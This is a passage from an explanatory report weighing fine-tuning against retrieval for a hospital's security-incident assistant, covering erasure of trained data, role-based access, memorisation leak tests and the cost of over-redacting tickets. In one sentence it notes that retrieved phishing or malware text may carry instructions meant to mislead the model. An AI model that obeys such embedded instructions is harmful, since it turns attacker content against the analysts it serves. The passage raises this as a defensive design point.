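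A fine-tuned model is easier to delete and retrain if the team trains only a small set of added weights, because it can keep them in a separate file and leave the base model unchanged. The team must also find any copies in which someone merged the added weights with the base model or rounded them to save space, along with backups and intermediate versions. The records manager can identify which files to delete from a provenance record that lists the tickets used to train each model.

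### Fine-tuning or a searchable store

The hospital could instead use retrieval, which keeps the tickets out of the model's weights. The tickets stay in a searchable store. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds the relevant tickets and gives them to the model along with the question.

With retrieval, a security team can restrict access by role, so that only research-security analysts can see the defence tickets. A fine-tuned model has no such divisions, so anyone who can query it can try to extract anything it has memorised. For retrieval to be safe, the software must search with the analyst's own permissions. If it uses a single account with broad access for everyone, an analyst could get a restricted ticket just by asking about it.

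Erasure is simpler too, because the hospital can delete the ticket, its entry in the search index and any saved answers based on it without retraining anything. New incidents also become available immediately, whereas a fine-tuned model contains no information about an incident until the next round of training.

However, the store contains complete records, so someone who broke into it could read all 120,000 identifiers, far more than an attacker is likely to extract from a model trained on redacted tickets. The hospital already runs this risk with its ticket system, so searching that system directly adds less risk than building a second copy. Retrieval also gives the model raw text from phishing emails and malware, some of which may contain instructions meant to mislead it.

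Fine-tuning is better for teaching a model to work consistently, such as by formatting notes or ranking alerts the way the hospital does. It can also help a small model perform well without reading many old tickets each time, but teaching these skills may not require 40,000 examples.

The hospital should probably try retrieval first and compare the resulting draft notes with analysts' notes. If the drafts fall short, it can fine-tune on about 2,000 carefully chosen tickets and keep using retrieval for facts about past incidents. At three identifiers per ticket, the same filter would miss about 120 identifiers in this smaller set, and staff could read all of the tickets in about 67 hours. The leak tests would still be necessary because small datasets tend to increase memorization.

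### The cost of removing too much

Filters also remove harmless words. If one in five removals is a mistake, the filter will delete about 29,400 harmless items from the 40,000 tickets along with 117,600 real identifiers. Some of the deleted words will be useful for training. Melissa, for example, is both a common first name and a well-known computer virus.

Excluding whole tickets can do more damage. If the privacy officer excludes every ticket about the website where patients see their records, the model will have no examples of attackers taking over patients' accounts. It may then misjudge alerts about such takeovers, much as Canale's malware detector misjudged the Microsoft programs missing from its training data.

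Minimisation does not require the hospital to accept such errors. The EDPB allows a developer to use personal data to avoid errors and bias, as long as the developer states this purpose clearly and other data would not be adequate. The team can first try replacing the excluded tickets with fictional ones about invented patients and have analysts check that the technical details are realistic.

The hospital can then test the model on some of the real excluded tickets, using a restricted system and staff who are already allowed to read them. Testing still counts as using personal data, but it does not put the tickets into the weights. If the model misses attacks on patients' accounts even after training on the fictional tickets, the privacy officer can decide whether to allow training on a small, hand-checked set of real ones. Until then, the hospital should leave those alerts to its analysts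 and existing detection rules.
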